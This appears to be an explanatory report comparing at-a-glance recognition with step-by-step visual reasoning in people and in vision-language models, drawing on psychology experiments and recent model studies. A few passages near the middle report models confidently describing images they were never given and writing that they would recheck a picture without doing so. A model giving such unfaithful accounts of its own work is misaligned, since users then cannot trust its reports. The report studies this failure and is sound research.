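# Recognition and reasoning in vision models: which questions a quick look can answer and which need detailed inspection

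## Two kinds of question about a picture

Some questions about a picture can be answered by recognition, from a single look. Others need visual reasoning, which takes several steps, such as searching the picture, counting things in it, following a line or comparing one part with another. Psychologists have long studied this difference, and it now matters in practice for vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text.

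Take a photograph of a long, crowded kitchen shelf. It holds twenty-three mugs. Many of them are red with red handles, many are blue or green with white handles, and just one is red with a white handle. Plates and tea tins stand among them. At one end there is a lamp, and its cable runs down the wall in a tangle with the cables of a kettle and a radio, to a row of three plugs. There is no drinking glass anywhere. Someone might ask:

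1. What room is this?
2. Is there a red mug?
3. Is there a red mug with a white handle?
4. How many mugs are there?
5. Which cable leads to the lamp?
6. Is there no glass at all?

A viewer can tell at a glance that the picture shows a kitchen and that it contains a red mug, since many red mugs are in view. Finding the red mug with the white handle requires checking the objects on the shelf. Many of them are red and many have white handles, so the viewer has to look for one that has both properties. Psychologists call this conjunction search. In feature search, by contrast, the target differs from everything else in one simple property, such as colour.

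Whether counting takes inspection depends on how many items there are. People can take in up to about four items at once and have to count beyond that, according to the psychology research summarized in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026). A glance is enough to count three mugs, but with twenty-three it gives only an estimate, such as "twenty or so". Vision-language models also seem able to estimate. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), which takes its tests from research on how children learn to count, compares the models to a child who can estimate but has no reliable routine for counting one by one.

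The cable clearly needs inspection, because the eye has to follow it from the lamp through every crossing, and one wrong turn makes the rest of the path wrong. The missing glass is less straightforward. If a glass stood in the middle of the shelf, a glance might well find it, and finding one glass is enough to answer the question. But a viewer can be sure there is no glass only after checking the whole shelf, including the dim gap behind the plates. So the same question can take little or much effort, depending on the true answer.

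### Recognition and visual reasoning

Recognition is naming an object, a scene or a property from one look, without working through the parts of the image. *CompoDistill* (2025), a technical paper on training multimodal models, summarizes it as the question "What is in this image?" and describes the process as matching learned patterns of texture, shape and colour to labels. Visual reasoning is answering a question about an image in several steps, where a later step needs the result of an earlier one. Counting mugs, for example, requires remembering which ones have already been counted.

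Researchers disagree about where recognition ends and reasoning begins. The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) defines visual reasoning as perception plus logic, and its examples include asking what colour a car is. Another survey, *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), treats recognition as an input to reasoning, not part of it. *CompoDistill* classes the counting questions in standard test sets as recognition. This report classes a question as recognition if one look is enough to answer it and as reasoning if not, so naming a car's colour is recognition and counting twenty-three mugs is reasoning.

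Something like this border appears inside the models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?*, tracked a model's attention, meaning the weight it gives each part of the image as it writes each word of its answer. With simple questions about objects and their properties, the weights stayed close to where they started. With mathematics problems about diagrams, they jumped to other regions, typically at least twice per answer. Answer length does not explain the jumps, since even the shortest mathematics answers contained more of them than the longest answers to simple questions. But the two sets of questions used different sorts of picture, so part of the contrast may come from the diagrams.

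### System 1 and System 2

The best-known names for fast and slow thinking are System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman adopted from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is fast and automatic, takes little effort, and people don't feel that they control it. System 2 is slow and effortful, needs attention, and fails when attention goes elsewhere. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book, takes many of its examples from seeing. System 1 tasks include recognizing anger in a woman's face, judging that one object is farther away than another, and reading the words on a large billboard. System 2 tasks include looking for a woman with white hair and counting the letter *a* on a page of text. By these examples, recognizing the kitchen and the red mug is a System 1 task, and counting the mugs is a System 2 task.

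Concentrating on one thing can make people miss another. In a film that Kahneman describes, viewers count the passes made by one of two basketball teams, and about half of them fail to notice a woman in a gorilla suit who is on screen for nine seconds. The fast system also keeps working during deliberate effort. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with fins at their ends still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Practice can also move a task from the slow system to the fast one, as when a chess master spots a strong move without working it out. Kahneman insisted that the two systems are a shorthand for describing such effects and do not explain them, and how well the shorthand fits vision is open to dispute.

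### How a model takes in an image

People use vision-language models to describe pictures, answer questions about them and carry out instructions that refer to them, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. These models are built on a language model, which processes text as tokens, small pieces of text that are each represented by a list of numbers. A picture therefore has to be converted into tokens too. Software cuts it into small square patches, and a network called the vision encoder turns the patches into numbers that capture what is in them. Another learned step, the projection, converts these numbers into image tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) describe this as the standard design. In the models they studied, the image tokens come before the user's question, and the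 language model processes both as one sequence.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives the patch size for its Claude models as 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 image tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models. Both companies shrink pictures that are too large. Claude's newer models accept at most 4,784 image tokens per picture, with a long edge of at most 2,576 pixels.

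Suppose a phone took the kitchen photograph at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. To fit Claude's limits, it has to be reduced to roughly 2,200 by 1,660. A white mug handle that was 40 pixels across is now about 22, smaller than one patch, so it shares a token with whatever is next to it. OpenAI offers a "low" detail setting for coarse understanding, which on GPT-6 Astra would reduce the same photograph to 512 by 384 pixels and the handle to about five. At that size the room should still be easy to name, but the handle may no longer be visible.

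The network runs the sequence of tokens through its layers and produces the first token of the answer. If the model answers immediately, it makes only this one pass before the answer begins. Because the number of layers is fixed, it does the same amount of computation for the room as for the tangled cable. Many models now do more computation by first writing thinking tokens, which are text a model writes for itself before it answers. Each new token takes another pass through the layers, with the image tokens and everything written so far as input.

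Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, measured how the extra computation affects accuracy, using four fairly small models and drawings of simple shapes. With thinking switched off, the models averaged between 87 and 91 per cent on four separate judgments, including naming the colour of a marked shape and telling which side of a line had more dots. When they had to combine several such judgments to tell which side had more red circles, with other shapes partly hiding the circles, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Switching thinking on raised it to 75.5 per cent. One of the four models did slightly worse with thinking, and in 42 per cent of its attempts it reached its length limit before answering.

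More thinking does not add anything to the picture, though. As *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out, the software encodes the image once, and the image tokens stay the same however long the model writes. The model can shift its attention among them, but it cannot recover a handle that was lost when the image was shrunk. For that it needs a tool, typically a program that crops or enlarges part of the original and returns the result as a new image. A crop of 400 by 300 pixels around the doubtful mug needs no shrinking, so the handle is 40 pixels across again. The crop uses about 165 tokens in Claude.

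### Why the difference matters to a user

A person who has just said "twenty-three" generally knows whether they counted or estimated, because counting takes effort they can feel. People have less insight into the judgements they make at a glance. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, remarks that nobody can trace how they came to believe that there is a lamp on the desk, and that people are often confident when they are wrong. Still, "did you actually count them?" is a sensible thing to ask a person. The user of a vision-language model has only the text, which reads the same whether the model counted or estimated. In an older example from Anthropic's collection of recipes for developers, the Claude model of the time was given a photograph of nine dogs and said there were ten. The same fluent reply went on to describe the colours of their coats and how attentively they faced the camera.

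This matters because models are worse at questions that need detailed inspection than at those a quick look can answer. Models tend to fail on the visual tasks that take people longest, according to *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025). Zhang and colleagues built an exam of tasks that need inspection, such as counting patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, following a rope through its crossings, and finding every scrap of fabric that matches a template. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent, and agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent. The exam has only 85 items, and its designers chose tasks that no single description of the picture could settle, so it shows models at their worst. Newer models have also come out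 since. But Anthropic and OpenAI still caution that their models' counts may be only approximate, and OpenAI adds that its models struggle to locate things precisely, such as the pieces on a chessboard.

A model can describe a picture in convincing detail even when it hasn't been given one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the pictures. On average, the models described visual details with full confidence more than 60 per cent of the time, down to car number plates and expiry dates. Those models are now out of date and the rate may have changed, but the finding that invented descriptions looked just like real ones still applies. Someone who asks how many mugs are in a kitchen photograph that failed to upload could get a number and have no reason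 to doubt it.

When users can see a model's reasoning, it is an unreliable guide to whether the model has checked the picture. Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models look again after writing such sentences. They let a model reason about one image, swapped in a similar image with a different correct answer, added a sentence like this to the reasoning and let the model continue. The largest model tested, a version of Qwen3-VL, scored 88.8 per cent on the new images when it was given them from the start, but 34.1 per cent after the swap. When the user asked it to look again in a separate message, the score rose to 85.4 per cent. The model could therefore use the new image, but a statement in its reasoning that it would check did not show that it had.

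In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted one false sentence about an image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's thinking, and left the image unchanged. They tested ten models on questions about everyday scenes that each model had answered correctly by itself. With the false sentence, the models gave the right answer only about half the time, compared with 94 per cent when an empty sentence was put in the same place. When a written description replaced the photograph, the models answered correctly despite the false sentence 86 per cent of the time, so they had less trouble contradicting their own text than checking it against a picture. Both experiments used models with downloadable weights, because the method requires control over the model's own thinking. The results therefore don't show how the leading closed models would do.

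## What people see at a glance and what they must search for

Psychologists distinguish a quick look from a detailed inspection mainly by timing people. When one look is enough, people should answer about equally fast however much else the picture contains. When it isn't, each additional item they have to check should add some time. The differences are small, so psychologists report them in milliseconds (ms), thousandths of a second.

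### One look

A button press is a poor measure of how fast people see because it includes the time they need to decide and move a finger. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, instead recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They flashed photographs that were new to the viewers for 20 ms each and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. About 150 ms after a photograph appeared, the signal over the front of the head began to differ between pictures with and without an animal, so by then the brain must have done enough visual processing to tell them apart. People typically get about 94 per cent of these judgements right and respond after 400 to 450 ms, so more than half of the reaction time comes after the brain has begun to separate the two kinds of picture.

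Training does not seem to shorten the time people need to categorize a photograph at a glance. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks. Afterwards, the participants judged new photographs as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the signal must pass through a certain number of stages, which practice cannot compress.

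DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, define core object recognition as the ability to tell what an object is from less than 200 ms of viewing, without any hint beforehand, and despite changes in the object's position, size, angle and background. Those changes make the task hard. A mug casts a different pattern on the retina each time someone sees it, and the brain has to recognize all of these patterns as a mug while distinguishing them from the patterns that bowls produce.

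According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the signal from the eye passes through a chain of brain areas, mostly in one direction, and each area describes the image in a new way. In the eye, no simple rule can separate the activity patterns for mugs from those for bowls. By the end of the chain, in the inferior temporal cortex, the patterns are far enough apart that a simple rule works. Each cell's activity is multiplied by a fixed weight, and the object is classified by whether the total passes a threshold. The chain makes information already in the image easier to read, without adding any. In 2012 the three researchers still considered the exact computation poorly understood.

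This speed applies to objects within about 10 degrees of the centre of view, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. The eyes usually rest on one spot for 200 to 500 ms, which is long enough to recognize what is there but not to check every object on a crowded shelf.

### Search slopes

To explain why some objects stand out from a crowd and others don't, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that the visual system registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, all over the picture at once. It registers them separately, so at this stage it detects red and white on the shelf but not which mug or handle has which colour. Working out which features belong to the same object, called binding, requires attention, which goes to one place at a time. If the theory is right, feature search should take about the same time however many items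 there are, while conjunction search should force people to check the items one by one. People should also sometimes combine features wrongly when they don't attend properly. In an earlier experiment with simple drawings of faces, people who answered too quickly made this kind of mistake on about a fifth of the trials.

To test the theory, Treisman and Gelade showed six people cards scattered with brown Ts and green Xs, with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters on each card. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the other Ts. In the other, the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. The viewers pressed one key if they saw a target and another if they didn't. Half of the cards had no target.

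For the green T, the response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of letters. The slope of this line, called the search slope, is the time each extra item adds. The total search time is a starting time plus the slope multiplied by the number of items. The table shows the starting times and slopes that Treisman and Gelade found, and the search times calculated from them for 10 and 23 items.

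| Target | Starting time | Search slope | 10 items | 23 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colour or shape, present | 448 ms | 3.1 ms per item | 0.48 s | 0.52 s |
| Unique colour or shape, absent | 514 ms | 25.1 ms per item | 0.77 s | 1.09 s |
| Combination, present | 398 ms | 28.7 ms per item | 0.69 s | 1.06 s |
| Combination, absent | 397 ms | 67.1 ms per item | 1.07 s | 1.94 s |

If people searched for mugs as they did for these letters, finding the red mug with the white handle among 23 mugs would take about 1.06 seconds. Finding it among ten would take 0.69 seconds, because the other thirteen mugs add 13 × 28.7 = 373 ms. If the target were the only yellow mug, those thirteen would add just 13 × 3.1 = 40 ms. The numbers for real mugs would differ, but the calculation would be the same.

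Treisman and Gelade tested whether difficulty or unfamiliarity could explain the straight line for the green T. Two of the six people kept practising until they had done 1,664 trials with it, and their search time still rose in a straight line with the number of items. In a second experiment, the slope was 20.5 ms per item when the shapes and colours were easy to tell apart and 55.1 ms when they were hard to tell apart, but both lines were straight. A third experiment showed that a search can be slow without going item by item. People looked for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, which sometimes took them three seconds, but the line flattened as the cards filled up because each added ellipse increased the search time by less than the one before.

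*Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2010) reports a much larger set of measurements, from three searches with displays of 3, 6, 12 or 18 items. *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, by Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, describes the data, nearly 112,000 trials by 28 people. In the easiest search, the target was a red vertical bar among green vertical bars. In the second, the other bars were a mix of green vertical and red horizontal ones, so only the combination of colour and orientation set the target apart. In the hardest, people looked for a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock, so that both digits had the same strokes in a different arrangement. Slopes are typically near zero for searches like the first, around 10 ms per item for the second and 30 to 60 ms for the third. Wolfe and colleagues describe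 search slopes as a continuum, and the second search falls well inside it, with about a third of the slope for the green T.

Average search times don't show how fast and slow answers differ. When the 2 was present, the fastest answers took about as long with 3 digits as with 18, but the slower answers spread out as the display grew. We would expect this if people check a few items at a time and sometimes find the target early by chance.

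### Why it takes longer to be sure that something is absent

Someone who checks 23 mugs one by one, in random order, will find the right one after 12 mugs on average, but has to check all 23 to be sure it isn't there. Item-by-item search therefore predicts that the slope for "no" answers will be about twice the slope for "yes" answers. Treisman and Gelade's slopes of 67.1 and 28.7 ms per item are not far from that ratio. The ratio was also roughly two in Wolfe and colleagues' data, wherever the slopes were clearly above zero, according to *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, a later attempt to model those results.

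People need time to confirm that a target is absent, even one they would have noticed at once. When they looked for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter on the card added about 3 ms to their response time if the target was there and 25 ms if it was not. Treisman and Gelade think that people notice such a target automatically, and that when nothing stands out they tend to look over the card to make sure, though not strictly letter by letter.

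People don't check everything when they search, so they have to decide when to stop. According to guided search, a theory Jeremy Wolfe has been developing since 1989, a signal builds up during the search, and the person gives up and answers "no" when it reaches a threshold. The threshold rises after the person misses a target and falls after a correct "no", so people learn how long to spend on a given kind of search. The theory also assumes that people remember only the last four to six items they rejected, so they may look at one item twice and never look at another. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* concludes, from a set of difficult searches, that the time people take to answer "no" depends on both how many items they examine and how long they spend on each.

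Stopping early leads to missed targets. In the search for the green T, people overlooked it on 8.2 per cent of the cards with 30 letters, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent on cards with fewer letters. Someone who says after two seconds that there is no glass on the kitchen shelf has probably decided they have looked long enough. That is a reasonable way to search, but the glass could still be there.

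### Counting, turning and tracing

Counting time also rises with the number of items, and the slope steepens abruptly at about four. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, report that each item adds 40 to 100 ms in groups of fewer than four. Counting such small groups, which psychologists call subitizing, feels effortless, and people rarely get it wrong. Beyond four, each item adds 250 to 350 ms, and counting takes effort and people often make mistakes. At that rate, counting the 23 mugs one by one takes six to eight seconds, far longer than finding one particular mug among them.

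Trick and Pylyshyn attribute the change to a stage of vision before attention that can pick out only a few objects at once. Others have suggested that small groups form familiar patterns (two objects make a line and three usually make a triangle), or that short-term memory holds four or five items and then has to be refilled. Pelland (2024), in *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention*, notes that hundreds of studies have not settled which mental systems are responsible.

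Subitizing depends on attention, which is a difficulty for Trick and Pylyshyn. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) had people judge small numbers of items while doing a second task. As the second task took up more attention, people became much less accurate. The researchers took this as support for a single mechanism that handles both small and large numbers and always requires attention. So a viewer who is thinking hard about something else may not be able to count even three mugs at a glance.

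People can also take longer to compare two shapes the further one is turned from the other. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, turned by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. When the same object appeared in the same orientation, people took about one second to recognize it. This time rose in a straight line with the angle, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The participants got only 3.2 per cent of the pairs wrong.

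All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. The slope of response time against angle fits a turning speed of roughly 60 degrees per second, so a quarter turn would take about a second and a half. Turning an object in depth, which changes the drawing completely, took no longer than turning the flat picture. This suggests people were working with the three-dimensional object they saw in the drawing. The findings can't show that anything in the brain literally rotates, but the comparison takes longer the further apart the two orientations are.

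Longer lines take longer to follow. In the 1980s, Pierre Jolicoeur and others studied this with tasks such as judging whether two marks lie on the same curve. People took longer when the marks were farther apart along the curve, even when the straight-line distance between them was the same. People can trace a curve without moving their eyes. Tracing the lamp's cable to its plug should therefore take longer if the cable makes a long detour, even if the plug is right under the lamp.

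Shimon Ullman's 1984 theory of visual routines describes what such tasks have in common. The visual system first builds a general description of the picture, whatever the question. It then applies a sequence of basic operations to this description, such as moving the focus of attention, following a contour or marking a place as done. A routine for counting mugs might consist of moving to an unmarked mug, marking it, adding one, and repeating this until none is left. The theory explains how people can answer new questions about a picture by combining a few operations in new ways. It is less informative about what the operations are. Ullman wrote that it was still unknown how people do even something as simple as comparing the lengths of two lines. They might apply a kind of internal yardstick, mentally shift one line onto the other, or do something else.

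### Where the line blurs

Treisman and Gelade's theory distinguished sharply between single features, which people find at once, and combinations, which they find by checking items one at a time. During the 1980s several groups of researchers found that people searched for combinations faster than this allowed, and Treisman later revised the theory. Guided search explains the faster searches by proposing that people use colour and other simple features, which the visual system registers across the whole picture at once, to choose where to look next, rather than choosing at random. Attention goes to the most promising place first. Someone looking for a red mug with a white handle can ignore the blue and green mugs. If 12 of the 23 mugs are red, the search should take about half as long as it would if colour gave no help.

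Knowing what belongs where also helps. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017), in *Five factors that guide attention in visual search*, point out that people quickly find a salt shaker or a light switch in rooms full of objects because several sources of information narrow the search to a small part of the view. In *Towards Interactive Search*, where people searched for real objects in trays, they even found objects faster by a combination of features than by shape alone. The median time was 628 ms for colour, 678 ms for a combination and 842 ms for shape.

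Knowing that a target is defined by a combination of features is little help in predicting how long it will take to find, because the search time added by each item, or slope, depends heavily on the details of the task. For bars that differ in colour and orientation, the slope is around 10 ms per item. *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* reports a slope of 81.9 ms per item for a combination search in an online experiment with more than 200 people, against 6.5 ms for a single feature.

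People also seem to search through items faster than they can recognize them. If each added item adds 30 ms to the time needed to answer "yes", people are getting through items at about 60 ms each, since on average they check only half of them. But recognizing an object takes at least 125 to 150 ms, even by optimistic estimates. Guided search explains this by comparing recognition to a car wash, where cars enter one after another but several are inside at the same time. An object would enter every 50 or 60 ms and take several times as long to go through. On this account search is both one-at-a-time and simultaneous, so the old question of which it is has no clear answer.

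A single sweep through the chain of brain areas is largely enough to recognize a mug in full view, which is a case of core recognition, but a mug half hidden behind a plate seems to need more. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, recognizing partly hidden objects depends on recurrent processing, in which activity in the brain's visual areas goes through further rounds, with later areas sending signals back to earlier ones. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* similarly describes recognition as fast and mostly running forwards, with the further rounds mattering most in ambiguous or complex scenes. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that show a second image immediately after the first, which should cut the further rounds short.

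Brain recordings also support this. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports two experiments, one with electrical recordings from 31 people and one with brain scans of 27. Recurrent activity substantially changed processing along the recognition pathway, first in the early visual areas and then in an area that deals with objects, where the shift was towards more complex features. The viewer notices none of this and takes no deliberate steps, so naming the half-hidden mug still counts as recognition, though it takes more processing than naming the mug in front.

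### Testing a question by adding load

There is no fixed list of what people can see at a glance, so the practical way to test a question is to give the viewer more to deal with while keeping the question the same, and see whether time or errors rise. A search can have more objects on the shelf, the cable can follow a longer path, and a mental rotation can use a larger angle. If time and errors both stay level, one look is enough. If either rises steadily, the question needs inspection, and the slope shows how much time or error each addition adds.

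The test should measure both time and errors, because people in a hurry can keep their times level by missing more targets. "Yes" and "no" answers should be analysed separately, since extra items may add almost no time when the target is there but slow the search when it isn't. The test should also cover a wide range of item numbers. If the counting question were tried with only one, two and three mugs, the slope would be almost flat, and people would seem able to count a whole shelf of mugs at a glance. The added items must be as large and clear as the first ones, or the test will measure how well people see small things.

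A rising line shows that a search takes longer as items are added, but it doesn't show why. The Psychonomic Society's *“Popout” and the Airbus A380* explains that people might examine all the items at once and still slow down as more are added, because each item gets a smaller share of their attention. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* explains the same slopes by eye movements, the limits of vision away from the centre of view, and the strategies people choose. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, agrees that researchers shouldn't infer "serial" or "parallel" directly from a slope, but argues that slopes still reveal a good deal about how a search works if used carefully.

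This test doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the viewer, so researchers can also give it to vision-language models, measuring thinking tokens instead of seconds. A model that answers in a single pass does a fixed amount of computation, so a harder search can show up only as more errors.

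## How well System 1 and System 2 describe seeing

Kahneman's terms describe the easiest and hardest visual questions well. Naming the room in the kitchen photograph is recognition, which fits System 1, and counting its mugs takes detailed inspection, which fits System 2. The terms describe the questions in between less well, and they are a poor guide to which questions vision-language models get right.

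### Where the terms fit

The two systems differ in speed, and so do the two kinds of question, as the timing experiments showed. They also differ in effort. Kahneman's main example of slow thinking is multiplying 17 by 24. People have to recall a method from school, carry out its steps in order and remember the partial results. Their muscles tense, their hearts beat faster and their pupils widen until they finish or give up. In *Two Systems in the Mind*, a published talk, Kahneman (2012) said the pupil's area grows by about 50 per cent. Counting 23 mugs is similar work on a smaller scale. The viewer has to keep a running total, and will probably lose count if someone starts talking. But the viewer cannot help seeing that the room is a kitchen, just as people cannot help reading a word in a language they know.

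The terms also explain why people often answer an easier question than the one asked, and rarely notice that they have done so. In his talk, Kahneman told the audience that a student named Julie could read fluently at the age of four, and asked for her grade average at university. Most people think of a number at once, by judging how precocious she was and picking a grade that is about equally impressive, although early reading is a weak predictor of grades. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives a visual example with a drawing of a corridor in perspective, where the figures are all the same size on the page. Asked which figure is larger as printed, people choose the one that seems farthest away, because they are judging how big it would be in a real corridor. In the same way, someone who looks at the kitchen shelf and says "about twenty" has judged how crowded it looks.

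### Slow looking without deliberation

Some visual tasks are serial without being deliberate, such as finding the red mug with the white handle or following a curve without moving the eyes. The mug search should be a System 2 task, since Kahneman's list includes looking for a woman with white hair, but it has little in common with multiplication. People get through an item every 50 or 60 ms, too fast to think "not that one" in words, and finish in about a second. They could not explain how they did it, beyond saying that they looked until they found the mug, and they could not explain how they followed the curve either.

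System 2 covers a very mixed set of activities. Kahneman's list also includes bracing for the starter gun in a race, walking faster than usual and filling out a tax form. By his account, System 2 activities share only a need for attention, and even this does not separate the two systems cleanly. Noticing something obvious also takes some attention, as the gorilla film showed, and so does counting just three objects.

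The table compares five tasks. The times for the mugs are estimates from the laboratory experiments with letters and simple shapes.

| Task | Time | Slower with more items? | Worse when attention is elsewhere? | Steps the person could write down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the room | under half a second | hardly | somewhat | no |
| Counting three mugs | under a second | slightly | yes | no |
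| Finding the red mug with the white handle | about a second | yes | yes | no |
| Counting 23 mugs | six to eight seconds | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiplying 17 by 24 | many seconds | does not apply | yes | yes |

Naming the room fits the description of System 1, and multiplying fits that of System 2. Searching for the mug depends on attention, as multiplying does, but like naming the room, it has no steps the person could report.

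One search can also involve both systems. Kahneman gives the example of someone meeting a white-haired relative at a busy station. Deciding to look for white hair makes it easier for that person to spot white-haired people from a distance. In his terms, System 2 has set up System 1 for the task. Guided search theory gives a similar but more detailed account, in which the viewer deliberately chooses the goal and the features that match it then draw attention without further effort.

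### What radiologists see in half a second

Practice can move a task from one system to the other. Kahneman lists parking in a narrow space under System 2 "for most people except garage attendants". In his talk he also gave the example of physicians who diagnose a disease at a glance, and said the diagnoses that come to mind unprompted for a very experienced physician tend to be correct. Researchers have tested this with radiologists by showing them scans too briefly for deliberate search.

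In the best-known of these experiments, in 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays for 200 ms. Experienced radiologists noticed more than 70 per cent of the abnormalities, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1. d′ (d-prime) measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, and 0 means guessing. A person with a d′ of 1 who leans towards neither "normal" nor "abnormal" is right about 69 per cent of the time. Later studies found about the same d′ for mammograms (breast X-rays) after 250 or 500 ms.

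In 2016 Karla Evans and colleagues showed that radiologists can sometimes pick out a woman with breast cancer from half a second's view of her other, healthy breast. Such images contain no obvious local sign of cancer, as *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* explains, so the impression may come from the texture of the tissue as a whole. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues gave 23 radiologists a glimpse of mammograms that had originally been reported as normal, from women later found to have cancer. Even some images with no visible sign of cancer looked abnormal to the radiologists more often than chance would predict.

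This kind of fast seeing requires training, at least at this level, but it is much less dependable than the glance that identifies a kitchen. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* describes a nodule detection task in which radiologists found 64 per cent of the nodules and people without medical training found 49 per cent. Radiologists' impressions also vary from one occasion to the next. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports an experiment in which 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms twice, after seeing them for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, only 13 radiologists had agreement of 0.6 or better between their own two sets of judgements, the usual minimum for a reliable measure. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

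More time does not seem to strengthen this kind of impression. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) compared radiologists' performance after half a second and after unlimited viewing, and found no consistent difference. This makes sense if the signal is spread over the whole image, since there would be no particular spot for a longer inspection to find.

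When there is a spot to find, practice may instead make the search faster. Experts look directly at 67 per cent of breast cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram, according to *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They may take in the whole image at once, or their attention may reach the cancer before their eyes first move. Attention can move faster and more often than the eyes, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. Simple features also guide it, such as a lung nodule's small size, white colour and round shape. In Kahneman's terms, both cases are a move from System 2 to System 1, but a search that has only become faster should still slow down when the scan contains more things that look like nodules.

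### Fast seeing can be inference

When people recognize what is in a picture, their first impressions often go beyond what it shows. Someone who sees Kahneman's photograph of an angry woman knows at once that she is about to say something unkind, probably in a loud voice. In his talk, Kahneman showed a shape that people read as B when it stands between A and C, and as 13 when it stands between 12 and 14. People who read it one way are not aware that they could have read it the other way.

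In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz used the term "unconscious inference" for cases where a viewer uses context and experience to reach a conclusion that the image alone does not settle, without being aware of any steps in between. System 1 therefore includes much more than naming things, and an answer can go beyond what the picture shows without slow reasoning.

### Do the properties belong together?

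Psychologists have raised a more general objection, which applies to every kind of thinking. Dividing thinking into two systems implies that certain properties occur together. *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), by David Melnikoff and John Bargh, considers four of them: whether a process is intentional, whether people can control it, whether they are conscious of it, and whether it is efficient, meaning that it uses little attention. Four yes-or-no properties can combine in 16 ways, but a theory with two types of process allows only two of these. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody had shown that the properties normally occur together, and that many processes combine properties from both types. For example, an experienced driver on an empty road is driving intentionally and can stop at will, but needs very little attention to drive.

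In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that a list of contrasts is not enough to establish that there are two systems. Further evidence is needed, such as evidence that one system can operate without the other. They also objected that many of the contrasts are matters of degree. Vision research supports this objection, since search slopes form a continuum with no gap between fast and slow searches.

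In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich replied to critics of dual-process theories. They agreed that the term "System 1" is misleading because it covers many separate processes, and preferred the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They also agreed that the long lists of properties attributed to each type are not definitions. They defined Type 2 processing as processing that needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and that lets people reason about imagined situations. Type 1 processes need no working memory and run automatically once triggered. The two types usually also differ in speed, effort and awareness, but they do not have to.

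Tests of this version on search have given mixed results. Geoffrey Woodman, Edward Vogel and Steven Luck found in 2001 that people searched a display about as efficiently as usual while their visual working memory was full of objects. Later experiments found that search slows down when people have to remember locations instead. So search uses working memory for locations but hardly uses working memory for objects. Counting 23 mugs is clearly Type 2, because it requires keeping a running total, and naming the kitchen is clearly Type 1.

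Kahneman knew the objections but kept the terms as shorthand. "System 2 calculates products" is short for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and should not be done while turning across traffic. He wrote this way because people find it easier to think about characters who do things than about abstract properties. For vision, this defence seems right within limits, since the terms do describe the two ends of a range.

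### What the terms mean in AI

AI researchers adopted the two names to describe how a model computes its answer. Yoshua Bengio titled a 2019 lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu, Jing Xu and colleagues use System 1 for a language model that answers directly, and System 2 for methods that first produce intermediate text, such as a chain of thought.

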